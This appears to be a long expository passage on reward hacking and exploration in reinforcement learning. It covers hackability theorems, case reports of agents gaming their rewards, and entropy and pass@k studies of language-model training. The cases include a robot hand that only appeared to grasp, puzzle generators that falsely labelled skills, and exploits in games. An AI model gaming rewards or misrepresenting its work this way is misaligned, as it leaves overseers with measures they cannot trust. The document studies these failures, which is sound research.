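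That safety disappears if the robot can clean each room with some probability. Suppose one policy cleans only the attic, half of the time, and a second always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic 40% of the time. The proxy gives the first policy 0.5 and the second 0.4, but their true values are 0.5 and 1.4.

This holds in general. For any environment with finitely many states and actions, Skalse and colleagues proved that two reward functions are unhackable on the set of all stochastic policies only if one of them gives every policy the same value or both rank all policies in the same order. The proof relies on the fact that expected return is linear in how often the agent visits each state and takes each action there:

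J(π) = Σ R(s, a) × F(s, a), summing over all states and actions,

where F counts the policy's visits, with later ones discounted. Each reward therefore has one direction in which it improves fastest. If two rewards have different directions, some small change in behaviour improves one and worsens the other. When the agent can choose any probabilities it likes, that change is always available.

The theorem still holds if the agent is restricted to nearly deterministic policies, or to policies whose proxy return is close to the best possible, so exploring little does not by itself make a proxy unhackable. Skalse and colleagues proved that for a finite set of policies, such as all the deterministic ones, every reward has at least one unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) derives the theorem about stochastic policies from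 a more general one and shows that the result for finite sets also requires that the policies' visit counts do not all lie on one line. Even if an unhackable proxy exists, the designer may have written a different one.

The definition is strict. It counts a pair of rewards as hackable even if they disagree only about policies that training would never reach. It also counts policies that score badly on the proxy and well on the true reward, though Skalse and colleagues note that an agent learning to wash dishes is unlikely to solve climate change in the process. They write that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking". *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the definition "clearly too restrictive".

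The theorem also does not strictly prove that a language model's proxy is hackable, though it very probably is in practice. The theorem applies only if, around at least one policy in the set, every small change of probabilities is possible. A network has too few parameters to make all those changes independently. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁵ possible three-token texts, and a policy needs separate probabilities for what follows each one. For infinite sets of policies without this freedom, Skalse and colleagues give one example that allows a useful unhackable proxy and one that doesn't.

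### Nothing in the reward favours a describable solution

A hack can be easy to explain. The robot stops behind the wall because the satellite signal counts that as an arrival, and this fully explains what it did. The claim that exploration makes solutions harder to explain therefore needs a separate argument.

The usual argument is that a reward scores results, so if two policies earn the same return, the reward doesn't favor the one people can describe. Suppose a task has 1,000 equally good policies and people could describe 10 of them. A search that picks one at random will return a policy people can't describe 99% of the time. A search that starts from human examples is more likely to return one they can describe, because people often demonstrate methods they can put into words, although some skills, such as riding a bicycle, are hard to explain.

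The weak premise is that the search picks without preference. Real searches have preferences that don't come from scoring the results. The delivery robot loses a point for every minute, which favours short routes, and a short route is often simple to describe. A language model starts from a policy learned largely from human writing, and training only reinforces answers it already sometimes produces. Even DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which skipped the stage of imitating worked examples, started from a model trained on ordinary text. Its search was still tied to human examples, though less closely than usual, and a KL penalty would keep it closer to them.

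Experiments are needed to determine how far training can drift from that starting point. Judging by the odds of discovering each behavior, the drift would probably be gradual, with each new behavior making a few stranger ones more likely. But those odds give no reason to expect the stranger behaviors to be harder to describe, unless solutions that are easy to describe are also rarer or score worse.

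### Mazes always have an optimal policy that people can follow

An agent can sometimes perform well with behaviour that is easy to describe. *There is no Accuracy-Interpretability Tradeoff in Reinforcement Learning for Mazes* (Mansour, Moshkovitz and Rudin, 2022) studies mazes with k box-shaped obstacles in d dimensions, where an agent must reach a goal in as few steps as possible. It proves that every such maze has an optimal policy in the form of a shallow decision tree, a series of simple tests ending in an action. The number of tests before each action grows no faster than log k + 2ᵈ, up to a constant factor.

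In two dimensions the construction works like this:

1. Extend the edges of all the obstacles into straight lines across the maze, and draw two more lines through the goal. The lines divide the maze into rectangles.
2. Calculate the shortest distance to the goal from each point where two lines cross.
3. Find the agent's rectangle by repeatedly halving the list of lines, as one looks up a word in a dictionary.
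4. Compare the rectangle's four corners, adding the distance from the agent to each corner and the distance from there to the goal, and head for the best one.

The proof shows that stopping at corners never makes the trip longer. With 100 obstacles, there are at most 201 lines in each direction, so the agent needs about 8 tests to find its column, 8 to find its row, and 3 to choose a corner. Someone who asked why the agent turned left could follow the answer in about 19 steps.

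The whole policy is harder to understand. Those 201 lines in each direction can create about 40,000 rectangles, and nobody would read a tree with that many branches. Mansour and colleagues measure interpretability by the depth of the tree, which determines how easily a person can check one decision, but not how easily they can predict what the agent will do across the maze. The bound also becomes useless as the number of dimensions rises, because the term 2ᵈ is more than a million at d = 20.

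The theorem refutes the idea that the best solution to a problem must be obscure, but not the argument about blind search, for which the paper offers some support. Mansour and colleagues show two optimal policies for the same maze that need trees of different depths. They also state that standard methods such as policy iteration, which repeatedly improves a policy until it is optimal, don't find interpretable policies. They designed their own algorithm to find one, and they give it a complete map of the obstacles, so it doesn't have to explore. They write that nobody knows whether an interpretable policy that performs well exists for Go, chess or protein folding.

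### When more exploration leads to tamer behaviour

In a standard textbook problem called cliff walking, an agent crosses a grid from one corner to another beside a cliff. It loses 1 point for each step and 100 points for stepping off the cliff, which also sends it back to the start. The shortest route runs along the cliff's edge, and longer routes keep some distance from it.

Two learning methods, Q-learning and SARSA, find different routes on this grid, even when both agents take random actions 10% of the time. Both keep an estimate Q of the return from each action in each state, and adjust it after every step. Q-learning uses the rule

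Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, ·) − Q(s, a)],

where s′ is the next state and α sets the size of the adjustment. The maximum means that Q-learning values the next state as if the agent will always choose its best action from there on. SARSA, named after the sequence state, action, reward, state, action, uses the action a′ that the agent actually takes next:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)].

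Suppose that on a square beside the cliff, walking on is worth −8, moving away from the edge or turning back is worth −10, and stepping off is worth −113. Q-learning gives the square a value of −8. With four actions and ε = 0.1, the agent walks on 92.5% of the time and takes each of the other three actions 2.5% of the time, so SARSA gives the square a value of about −10.7 on average. That difference is larger than the reward lost by taking the two extra steps needed to walk one row further from the edge.

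As a result, Q-learning learns the route along the edge, and SARSA learns a longer, safer one. Q-learning's route is better for an agent that never explores. But it passes through ten squares beside the cliff, and a 2.5% chance of stepping off at each adds up to a 22% chance of falling per trip. During training, Q-learning therefore gets less reward per trip than SARSA. The textbook section *On-Policy Learning* makes the same point with a robot near the top of a flight of stairs, where the optimal route can be dangerous if the robot explores.

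Here, exploration favours a solution with a margin for error if the learning method takes the random actions into account. The same effect could discourage fragile hacks. A trick that needs 20 exact moves in a row succeeds only 36% of the time if the agent makes a wrong move 5% of the time, but an easy hack, such as parking anywhere behind the clinic, would still work with the same error rate. SARSA keeps a safe distance only from dangers that the reward penalises, and only while the random actions continue. If ε gradually falls to zero, both methods end up taking the path along the edge of the cliff.

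More exploration can also help an agent abandon a hack. Skalse and colleagues note that some known reward hacks did not earn the highest possible proxy reward, because agents often settle on mediocre policies. Suppose the robot has settled on the back wall, for 13 points, when the city opens a bridge that allows a real delivery in 12 minutes, for 18 points. A robot that still tries new routes will find the bridge and drop the hack, even though its designers never corrected the reward.

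Escaping a cheat this way is much harder when the reward is only pass or fail. A cheat that always passes earns the maximum reward, so an honest solution can at best equal it. When every rollout in a group passes, GRPO doesn't push the model toward either one. More exploration helps only if the cheat sometimes fails. If the cheat passes 70% of the time and honest solutions pass 95% of the time, training will favour honest solutions once the model produces them often enough.

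### Which steps are proved

More independent rollouts certainly make a rare behaviour more likely to appear, and GRPO's formula determines how much credit a lone success receives. Skalse and colleagues proved only that a proxy misranks some pair of policies. Nobody has proved that training will reach those policies, or that a wider search will reach them sooner.

Repeated reinforcement plausibly makes a rare hack common, though this depends on how the updates interact over a whole training run. The argument about description is weaker. It assumes that describable solutions are a small share of the good ones, and nobody has counted them for programming tasks or for Go. Even if they are rare, their rarity would explain why search without human examples finds obscure solutions, but not why a wider search would make the solutions more obscure.

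The effect of exploration on hacking depends mainly on the reward. If a hack scores higher than every honest solution, a wider search is more likely to find it, and training will tend to keep it. But if an honest solution scores higher, a wider search can lead the agent away from the hack.

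## Case reports of solutions nobody expected

Training does sometimes reach policies that the proxy reward ranks wrongly, and researchers have traded stories about such surprises for decades. Two papers collect some of these stories. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) gathers 32 from digital evolution, a field in which a program copies candidate solutions with random changes and keeps the ones that score best. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) adds 26, mostly from other parts of machine learning. The stories include both discoveries and reward hacks.

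### Where the stories come from

Lehman and colleagues sent a call to researchers' mailing lists, received 90 submissions and chose a "greatest hits" collection. The people who submitted a chosen story became co-authors, so they vouch for it themselves. Dharna and colleagues posted a public call and approached researchers directly, some of whom had already told them a story in conversation. Sixteen of their accounts are new, and the other ten come from interviews, papers and posts. The team sometimes asked the researchers for details of published cases, and promised contributors a chance to read the paper before its final release. Both papers therefore rely mainly on the people who did the work to check the accounts, not on anyone repeating the work.

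One well-documented case is enough to refute the claim that something can't happen. But we can't tell from case reports how often it happens, because nobody counted the runs in which nothing odd occurred. Twenty-six surprises would be a rate of 2.6% in 1,000 training runs, but only 0.0026% in a million.

The selection also favours certain stories, since people don't submit accounts of agents that learned a task as intended. Dharna and colleagues asked for surprises "especially if it could be seen as unsafe", which probably brought in more hacks than discoveries. But some hacks go unreported, either because nobody notices them or because, as Lehman and colleagues point out, researchers usually fix the fault, run the experiment again and publish only the final success.

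Lehman and colleagues suggest a survey to find out how common such surprises are. Unexpected behaviour may well be "commonplace in modern AI", as Dharna and colleagues conclude from their collection, but 26 chosen examples can't show that it is.

### Go moves that broke convention

In 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind, played a match against the Go champion Lee Sedol. Its 37th move in the second game was a shoulder hit on the fifth line from the edge of the board, though players learn to make that move only on the third or fourth line. David Silver, who was in Seoul with the DeepMind team, recalls that players thought the operator might have made a mistake. In DeepMind's London office, according to Marc Lanctot, the colleague explaining the game to the others paused, and the group spent the next hour or two trying to work out the plan behind the move. AlphaGo won the game,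 and Silver gives much of the credit to the pattern the move created in the middle of the board.

Silver attributes such moves to self-play, in which the program plays against itself. It tries new variations and adopts those that work against its current style, repeating this millions of times. Each change can be tiny, but together they can produce a style very different from the one the program started with.

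DeepMind could follow how AlphaGo Zero, a successor to AlphaGo, learned Go without human knowledge of the game. Go players memorise joseki, standard corner sequences that people have refined over thousands of years. During 40 days of training, AlphaGo Zero found the joseki that people play, then dropped some of them in favour of its own, which top players now study.

A search with no human games to copy still found human solutions first, and departed from them only as it became stronger. This suggests that the unfamiliar patterns came partly from playing well and not only from trying odd moves. But more training also meant more games explored, so the two causes are hard to separate. Neither Silver nor Lanctot describes versions that differed in how much they explored.

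Players could eventually see why Move 37 was good, but the reason they worked out afterwards may not be the program's.

### A quantum experiment with one dimension too many

In March 2014 the physicist Mario Krenn set a program to design experiments with entangled photons, particles of light whose properties are linked. In his simplified picture, a two-dimensional entangled pair is either both red or both green. A three-dimensional pair has a third option, both blue. Krenn wanted more complex entanglement from equipment that his laboratory already had. The program worked like this:

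1. It picked lasers, beam splitters, crystals and other parts from a virtual toolbox and assembled them at random.
2. It calculated the quantum state that the set-up would produce.
3. It reported the set-up if all the photons were maximally entangled.
4. It added any set-up with a useful result to the toolbox, so that later attempts could use the whole arrangement as one part.

Krenn let the program use two crystals that could each produce a three-dimensional pair. He assumed the best possible result was 3 × 3 = 9 dimensions. A week later, the program had found a set-up with 10.

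Krenn had assumed that each crystal would produce one pair of photons. In the program's design, one crystal produced all four photons, but which crystal did so was undetermined under quantum mechanics. Because of how their paths overlapped, the photons seemed to have passed through both crystals, so the choice of crystal became another property in which they could be entangled.

It took Krenn and his adviser, Anton Zeilinger, a few days of discussion to understand this. The program had rediscovered a technique from a famous experiment of the early 1990s. Krenn didn't know about the technique, and nobody had connected it with this kind of entanglement. The "impossible" result contradicted his assumption but no law of physics. The physicists then extended the idea to other cases by hand. They later noticed that the number of ways to combine one, two, three and four sources was 1, 1, 6 and 6,240,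 a sequence known from graph theory, the mathematics of networks. They now use graphs to design new experiments.

The search behind this discovery is the most clearly described in the collection. The search was random at first and then built on its own successes. Krenn says the growing toolbox made it much faster, but he gives no figures and doesn't report what random assembly alone would have found. The program also produced a list of laboratory parts and their arrangement, which a physicist can read. A neural network controlling the same equipment might have taken far longer to understand.

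### A boat, a robot hand and a game of hide-and-seek

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained to score points in the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Most people take the goal to be finishing the race quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around it. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and repeatedly hit three targets, timing each lap so that they had just reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but still scored on average 20% more than human players.

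DeepMind (2020) treats the points as a shaping reward, which gives credit for steps towards a goal, and explains that the points changed the optimal policy from racing to circling. An agent that explored perfectly would therefore circle too. An agent that explored less might have missed the lagoon and finished the race, but only because it failed to find the highest-scoring strategy. OpenAI's post doesn't describe how the agent explored or compare it with one that explored differently, so it is much better evidence of a bad reward than of an effect of exploration. Dharna and colleagues add that the course layout contributed, since the agent would probably not have learned to circle without the lagoon.

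A natural remedy is to let people judge the behaviour directly. OpenAI researchers tried this in 2017 to train a robot hand to grasp objects. The agent began with random movements. Every so often, a person watched two video clips and chose the one that came closer to a grasp, and the training program calculated a reward from these choices. The agent learned to put the hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping the object.

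If an early movement happened to look like a grasp from that one camera angle, the person's approval would have made it more common, even if the agent had no idea of deceiving anyone. A lucky cheat on a coding test becomes a habit in the same way. The researchers solved the problem by adding visual cues that helped people judge depth. They did not report changing how the agent explored.

OpenAI's 2019 hide-and-seek agents produced a longer series of surprises. Two teams played in a simulated space with movable blocks, walls and ramps. The hiders earned reward for staying out of sight and the seekers for finding them. Both teams kept learning, so each team's improvements gave the other new problems to solve. This led to new behaviour without any separate reward for novelty.

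In the first version the space had no edges, so the hiders picked up a wall and ran away behind it forever. The researchers enclosed the space and added a penalty for leaving it. The hiders then learned to block the entrances to rooms, and the seekers learned to use ramps to climb over the walls, which were the kinds of strategy the researchers had hoped for. Later, the seekers climbed onto a box and rode it across the floor to the hiders' shelter, because the simulator let agents push themselves along even when their feet weren't on the ground. The hiders found that a ramp pushed into a corner at the right angle would pass through the wall and out of the game.

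The same training produced the barricades and the box-surfing, and only the researchers' idea of a fair game, not the reward, distinguished between them. The account doesn't compare these agents with others that faced a fixed opponent, which would have tested whether competition was responsible for these strategies. It also doesn't separate the effect of the search from that of the simulator's bugs, without which the agents could not have surfed.

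### Language models and the programs that grade them

A team led by Paul Christiano at OpenAI trained a language model too hard on a score for positive sentiment. The score came from a reward model, a second network trained on people's judgments of text. The language model began to steer every story towards a wedding party. Usually the plot got there in a reasonable way, but at least once the model broke off the story and began an unrelated one about a wedding. Later testers also got wedding parties with every prompt they tried, though all their prompts came from fiction.

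Christiano's explanation is that the reward model measured sentiment poorly and scored weddings more confidently than other happy events. If so, a wedding was the most reliable way to get a high score from any starting point. This is plausible, but the account doesn't include a test of it, such as lowering the score for weddings to see what replaced them. The trained model's output was also less varied than it had been at the start. Some exploration must have produced the first weddings, but by the end the model was exploiting a very narrow strategy.

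ACES, a system by Pourcel and co-workers, was designed to produce a variety of programming puzzles. One language model writes the puzzles and another labels the skills that each one requires. The system tries to fill as much as possible of an archive that has a place for every combination of ten skills, or 1,024 places if each skill is either needed or not. In one experiment, the researchers started the archive with only three puzzles. The first model began to add comments to the top of simple programs that falsely described them as requiring advanced skills, and the second model copied those descriptions into its labels. As a result, the archive filled up with puzzles that looked more varied than they were.

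The system's own measure indicated wide exploration, but the code hardly varied. The researchers found the cause by reading the programs and fixed the problem by hiding the comments from the labelling model. The failure appeared when the starting material was unusually narrow, which is some evidence that wide exploration did not cause it.

### Cases in which someone changed the search

Peter Whidden's agent for the video game Pokémon Red is one of the few agents whose exploration setting changed. Whidden rewarded it for novelty. At each step, the program compared a shrunken image of the screen with those it had stored. If none was similar enough, the agent earned a reward and the program stored the new image. The agent soon left its starting room, then stopped in a part of the first town with moving water, flowers and passers-by. If the water and flowers each had 4 frames of animation and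 one passer-by could stand in 30 places, that one view would give up to 480 different screens.

Whidden raised the threshold for how much a screen had to differ to count as new. With the novelty bonus harder to earn, the agent went on to explore the rest of the map. This complicates the general claim about wide exploration, because an agent can collect a lot of exploration reward while standing in front of a flower bed.

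A case from NetHack, a dungeon game, comes closer to supporting the claim that better exploration finds more hacks. The agent had to reach a character called the Oracle, who lives somewhere between the fourth and ninth levels. Klissarov and colleagues gave it an additional reward based on a language model's judgment of what progress in the game looks like. It succeeded in 40% of attempts, where earlier methods had often failed, but it never left the first level. It killed and ate a yellow mold, which causes hallucinations in which every monster keeps changing appearance, and waited until a monster next to it looked like the Oracle. This counted as success because the program checked only the symbol on the screen.

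Earlier algorithms had not found this trick. Klissarov and co-workers speculated that their reward made the agent explore more deeply and so encounter rarer parts of the game. That is a reasonable guess, but the methods differed in what they rewarded as well as in how much they explored.

OpenAI researchers gave two Minecraft agents the same kind of reward-based training. Both had first learned to imitate people's play from videos, one from a broad range of play and the other from only the first few minutes of games, when people make basic tools. Because of a flaw in the reward program, an agent could earn a reward for an item it hadn't made and couldn't use. The item appeared in the inventory if the agent clicked on it in the recipe book and closed the inventory quickly enough. The agent with the broad training, but not the other, fell into this habit and never learned to make a pickaxe.

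The researchers hypothesize that the second agent already had a strong tendency to make real tools, which led to larger rewards later. This fits the idea that the more probable success gets reinforced first. However, this is only one comparison, and it varied the agents' starting policy, not how widely they searched.

Two walking robots show a more direct link between exploration and surprise, because both came from methods that look for many different solutions at once. For a six-legged robot, the program kept the fastest way of walking for every combination of how long each foot touched the ground. It found a way to walk with no foot ever touching the ground, which the researchers had assumed was impossible. The robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows. Batra and co-workers later ran a similar search on a humanoid robot and removed the usual rule that ends an attempt when the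 robot falls. The robot dropped to the floor at once and moved itself forward with its hips.

The demand for variety clearly mattered here, because a search for the single fastest walk would have had no reason to keep a slower robot that walked on its elbows. For the humanoid, the absence of the rule mattered too, because the rule would have ended every attempt before the robot used its hips. Dharna and colleagues conclude from the resemblance between the two robots that such unexpected solutions are "the rule and not the exception". But both teams had explicitly asked for walks that hardly used the feet.

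### Surprising, but usually easy to explain

Lehman and colleagues define surprise as an outcome that differs significantly from what the observer expected. On that definition, surprise depends on what people believed beforehand, and an explanation can remove it within minutes. A video was enough to explain the elbow-walking robot, and the boat's circles make sense to anyone who knows that the targets reappear. Because so many of the stories seem obvious afterwards, Lehman and colleagues warn readers about hindsight bias, the tendency to think an outcome was predictable once one knows it.

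The collections probably make such solutions look easier to explain than they are, because unexplained results make poor anecdotes. They do include a few unexplained solutions. In one experiment from Dharna and colleagues' collection, a network applied forces to two robot-control agents and earned reward when the first did better than the second. It seemed to tell them apart and push the second harder. The researchers suspected it recognised the agents by the situations they got into, but they never worked out the full mechanism.

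An unfamiliar solution can still be easy to explain. Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici evolved small wheeled robots to drive towards a light. In the textbook design, each of two light sensors controls the wheel on the opposite side, and the robot steers towards the light with small corrections. Many of the evolved robots spun their way there instead. Watson and Ficici found that a very large range of control settings produced spinning, while only a tiny range gave the delicate balance that the textbook method needed. Spinning also worked better at high speed and got stuck in corners less often.

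This supports part of the argument about blind search, because the solution people expected made up a small share of the ones that worked. But the more common solution was also simple to describe.

Adrian Thompson's electronic circuit was much harder to explain. An evolutionary algorithm rearranged the connections on a reconfigurable chip, and after 5,000 generations the circuit could perfectly tell a high-frequency signal from a lower one. When Thompson switched off the parts that had no connection to the main circuit, expecting no effect, the circuit performed worse. It also worked only at the temperature of the laboratory and relied on small manufacturing quirks of that chip. Lehman and colleagues can say only that it used "some type of subtle electromagnetic coupling".

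The algorithm could use such effects because Thompson tested the candidates on a real chip. In a simulator that treated disconnected parts as inactive, it could not have used them, however many candidates it tried. So the circuit may be hard to explain more because of the physical effects available to the search than because of how widely it searched. The account includes no narrower search on the same chip that could settle the question.

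## Experiments on whether more exploration gives better solutions

Unlike most of the case reports, some experiments compare a wider search with a narrower one. The oldest used video games, where the right kind of exploration let agents succeed at games they had completely failed before. Experiments with language models show smaller and less consistent gains.

### Montezuma's Revenge

In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the player earns no points until reaching a key, which requires climbing ladders, crossing a rope and jumping over a skull. The game resembles the corridor with twenty doors. DeepMind's DQN agent, which used ε-greedy exploration, mastered many other Atari games but scored 0 on this one. An average human player scores about 4,750.

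In 2016, Marc Bellemare and co-workers at DeepMind added a count bonus. Because game screens rarely repeat exactly, their program estimated the probability of a screen before (ρ) and after (ρ′) the agent saw it once more, and calculated a pseudo-count:

N = ρ(1 − ρ′) ÷ (ρ′ − ρ).

If the estimate rises from 1/100 to 2/101, N is 1, as if the agent had seen the screen once before. If the estimate barely rises, N is large and the bonus is small. With the bonus, the agent averaged about 3,500 points and reached 15 rooms, compared with 2 rooms without it.

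Yuri Burda and co-workers at OpenAI introduced random network distillation in 2018. It computes the bonus without using probabilities. One network with fixed random weights turns each screen into a list of numbers, and a second network learns to predict that list. The bonus is the prediction error, which is large for unfamiliar screens and shrinks as the second network trains on similar ones. The agent averaged 8,152 points, compared with 2,497 for the same learning algorithm without the bonus.

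Go-Explore, from Adrien Ecoffet and co-workers at Uber, averaged over 43,000 points without any knowledge specific to the game. It works like this:

1. Shrink each screen to a coarse image, treat screens with the same coarse image as one place, and store a route to each place.
2. Pick a stored place, preferring those the agent has seldom visited, and go back to it.
3. Take random actions from there, and store any new places or better routes.
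4. Train a policy to reproduce the best routes even when random disturbances interfere.

In the corridor, an agent that could restart from the last door it had opened would need about 40 button presses, two per door on average, instead of about a million attempts from the start. Go-Explore's actions are as random as those of the crudest method, but it did better because it began them from stored places. The original version returned to those places by reloading saved states of the game, which a physical robot can't do. These agents also played for very different lengths of time, so comparisons within one study, such as Burda's, are better evidence than the ranking of the scores.

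### Language models that narrow too early

Pretraining usually enables a language model to solve some problems by luck before reinforcement learning starts, so it seldom has to search as long as an Atari agent for its first reward. A more common problem is that it stops exploring too soon. In entropy collapse, the policy concentrates on a few continuations early in training, and its scores then level off. *Entropy-preserving reinforcement learning* (Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues, 2026) shows that many common training algorithms reduce entropy in normal operation, and with it the variety of attempts.

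Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, fitted a simple relation between entropy H and test performance R:

R = −a·e^H + b,

where a and b are constants. When entropy reaches zero, performance reaches its ceiling, b − a. An online summary of the paper (2025) describes runs on eleven models from four families, with three algorithms and no KL penalty. After 200 updates, about a twelfth of the training, entropy had fallen by 73% and the models had made 76% of their eventual gain. The formula gives the same 76% if entropy starts at 0.3, a value chosen here for illustration.

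The cause of the narrowing lies in which tokens training reinforces. For a small update, the change in entropy is approximately

ΔH ≈ −Cov(log π, Δz),

where π is the probability of each option and Δz is the change in its raw score. Suppose the delivery robot takes the main road 95% of the time. Raising the main road's score by 0.1 lowers the policy's entropy by about 0.014, and raising the canal path's score by 0.1 increases it by about as much. Most of the answers that earn reward are ones the model already favoured, so the first kind of update dominates.

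Cui and co-workers therefore restrained the few tokens that contribute most to the covariance. Clip-Cov leaves some of them out of the update, while KL-Cov applies a KL penalty to them. *Recipe* (2025), their page for the training library verl, gives average scores over seven mathematics tests for two sizes of Qwen2.5, an open model from Alibaba. Compared with plain GRPO, KL-Cov raised the average from 38.6 to 40.6 for the model with 7 billion parameters and from 45.8 to 52.2 for the one with 32 billion. The larger model gained 15.0 points on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), equivalent to four or five of its 30 problems. They claim improvements on every test, but Clip-Cov scored slightly below GRPO on one of them, AMC, at both sizes.

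These results show that protecting variety can help, but they don't establish that a model must give up entropy to improve, as Cui and co-workers suggested in writing that performance is "traded from policy entropy". Entropy falls and scores rise as training goes on, so a curve can fit the two closely even if neither causes the other.

Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, tested whether a model must lose entropy to improve. They measured the entropy of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model before training. During training, they applied an entropy bonus whenever entropy fell below that level, and strengthened the bonus for as long as entropy stayed below it. Entropy dipped, recovered and then fluctuated around its starting value, while accuracy on the 2024 AIME kept rising. A run without the bonus improved quickly at first,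 then levelled off at a lower score. The model therefore did not need to lose entropy to improve.

Jin and colleagues also found no general rule that more entropy means better scores. During training, the rank correlation between entropy and average accuracy was +0.63 on an instruction-following test, close to zero on the 2025 AIME, and −0.89 on a coding test. The correlation also depended on how they scored the same test. On AMC problems from 2023, entropy had a correlation of −0.13 with average accuracy, but +0.59 with the chance of at least one success in 64 attempts.

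### New solutions, or old ones made more likely?

The gap between one attempt and many is at the centre of a dispute about what RLVR does. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. From n sampled answers to a problem, of which c are right, they estimated it as

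pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. This is the chance that k answers drawn from the sample include a right one.

Pass@1 and pass@k can move in opposite directions. Suppose a model solves each of two problems 2% of the time, so its pass@1 is 2% and its pass@256 is 99%. If training makes it solve one problem 90% of the time and the other never, pass@1 rises to 45% and pass@256 falls to 50%. The trained model is far more useful to someone who asks once, even though it can no longer solve one of the problems.

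Yue and colleagues found this pattern in models from the Qwen2.5 and LLaMA families, on tests of mathematics, programming and reasoning about images. Trained models did better with few attempts, but the models they started from overtook them with tens or hundreds. On the Minerva mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter starting model was about 9 points ahead of its trained version at 128 attempts. The table shows results for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 during GRPO training on 2,000 competition problems, with 821 similar problems held back for testing.

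| Training steps | Training problems, 1 attempt | Training problems, 256 attempts | New problems, 1 attempt | New problems, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

After training, the model solved about 43 fewer of the new problems within 256 attempts than it had before. On the 2024 AIME, a similar trained model solved 19 problems, all among the 23 that its starting model could solve.

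Lucky guesses could inflate such figures. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model guessing at random would have a 64% chance of getting a problem right at least once in the 1,024 attempts that Yue and co-workers allowed. They therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. Guessing explains some of the successes but not the overall pattern. On a set of school-level problems, the starting model had at least one valid solution for 24 of the 25 hard problems it got right, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On the AIME, the starting model had at least one for 5 of 6, and the trained model for 4 of 6.

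They also varied exploration in three ways. Raising the number of rollouts per problem from 8 to 32 improved pass@128, but it stayed below the starting model's. This run stopped after 220 steps. Adding a light KL penalty left pass@1 about the same and lowered pass@128 considerably, even though the penalty is supposed to keep a model close to its starting policy. Finally, they raised the trained model's sampling temperature until its entropy matched the starting model's. Its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the starting model's, so lost entropy explains only part of the lost range.

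Their broader conclusion, that trained models use only reasoning already present in the starting model, needs more caution. They based it partly on the probability the starting model gave to the trained model's answers, but they checked this for only two problems. There are also small exceptions. After 150 steps, GRPO had raised pass@256 on the easier MATH-500 test from 96.2% to 97.2%, and another algorithm, Reinforce++, slightly raised it on the competition problems. And because a language model gives every possible text some probability, whether a solution counts as "new" depends on how many attempts the starting model is allowed.

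The opposing evidence comes from longer training. In *ProRL* (2025), Mingjie Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA reported that prolonged training let a small model solve some problems that it had failed before training, no matter how many attempts it made. In the follow-up *BroRL* (2025), Liu, Lu and colleagues started with a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had stopped improving after 3,000 training steps on mathematics, code, science, puzzles and following instructions. They continued its training in two separate runs, one with 16 rollouts per problem and the other with 512.

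| Continued training | Hours | Rollouts generated | Mathematics | Code | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 61.69 | 52.00 | 61.29 |
| 16 per problem | 133.8 | 10.4 million | 62.02 | 52.74 | 61.45 |
| 512 per problem | 98.1 | 11.2 million | 62.62 | 53.31 | 62.71 |
| 512 per problem | 122.8 | 14.1 million | 62.85 | 53.48 | 62.82 |
| 512 per problem | 173.8 | 20.0 million | 63.03 | 54.20 | 63.09 |

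The larger groups did better on all three scores with a similar number of rollouts. They also took less time, partly because they used the hardware more efficiently. But the difference in scores was small. Over more than 10,000 individual results, the advantage on a single attempt was 0.33 percentage points, which is very unlikely to be chance but would be hard to notice in use. The runs also differed in the number of problems per step and the learning rate, and Liu and colleagues tried no group size between 16 and 512.

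They offer an explanation that could also account for the narrowing Yue and co-workers saw. When training makes one right answer more probable, other answers must lose probability, and a right answer that is missing from the group earns no reward to offset that loss. A right answer with a probability of 1% is missing from 85% of groups of 16, but from only 0.6% of groups of 512. The derivation covers only a single update and a choice of one token, so it is at most a plausible account of a whole run.

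*BroRL* doesn't settle the dispute, which is about how trained models compare with the original model over many attempts. Its main comparison uses single attempts and an already trained model. Extra training steps alone probably don't explain the long runs' results, since pass@256 fell steadily over the 450 steps in the first table. The long runs also covered more kinds of task, periodically reset the reference policy, and loosened the limit on how much an update can raise a rare token's probability. Any of these changes might have preserved or widened the model's range of solutions. For now, the best-supported view is that short RLVR runs mostly make existing solutions more likely. RLVR may also find new ones, but the evidence for that is much weaker.

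### Which entropy disappears

Yu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, argue that average entropy is a poor guide because it combines uncertainty of different kinds. For each problem, it splits into two parts:

H = p₊H₊ + p₋H₋,

where p₊ and p₋ are the shares of right and wrong answers, and H₊ and H₋ are the average entropies within them. Suppose right answers have an entropy of 0.2 and wrong ones 0.6. If training raises the share of right answers from 30% to 80%, the average falls from 0.48 to 0.28 although neither kind has become less varied. In all 12 trained models they examined, wrong answers did have the higher entropy, and a stricter comparison within the same questions clearly confirmed it for 10. Some of the fall that Cui and co-workers described as the price of better performance may thus be a result of it.

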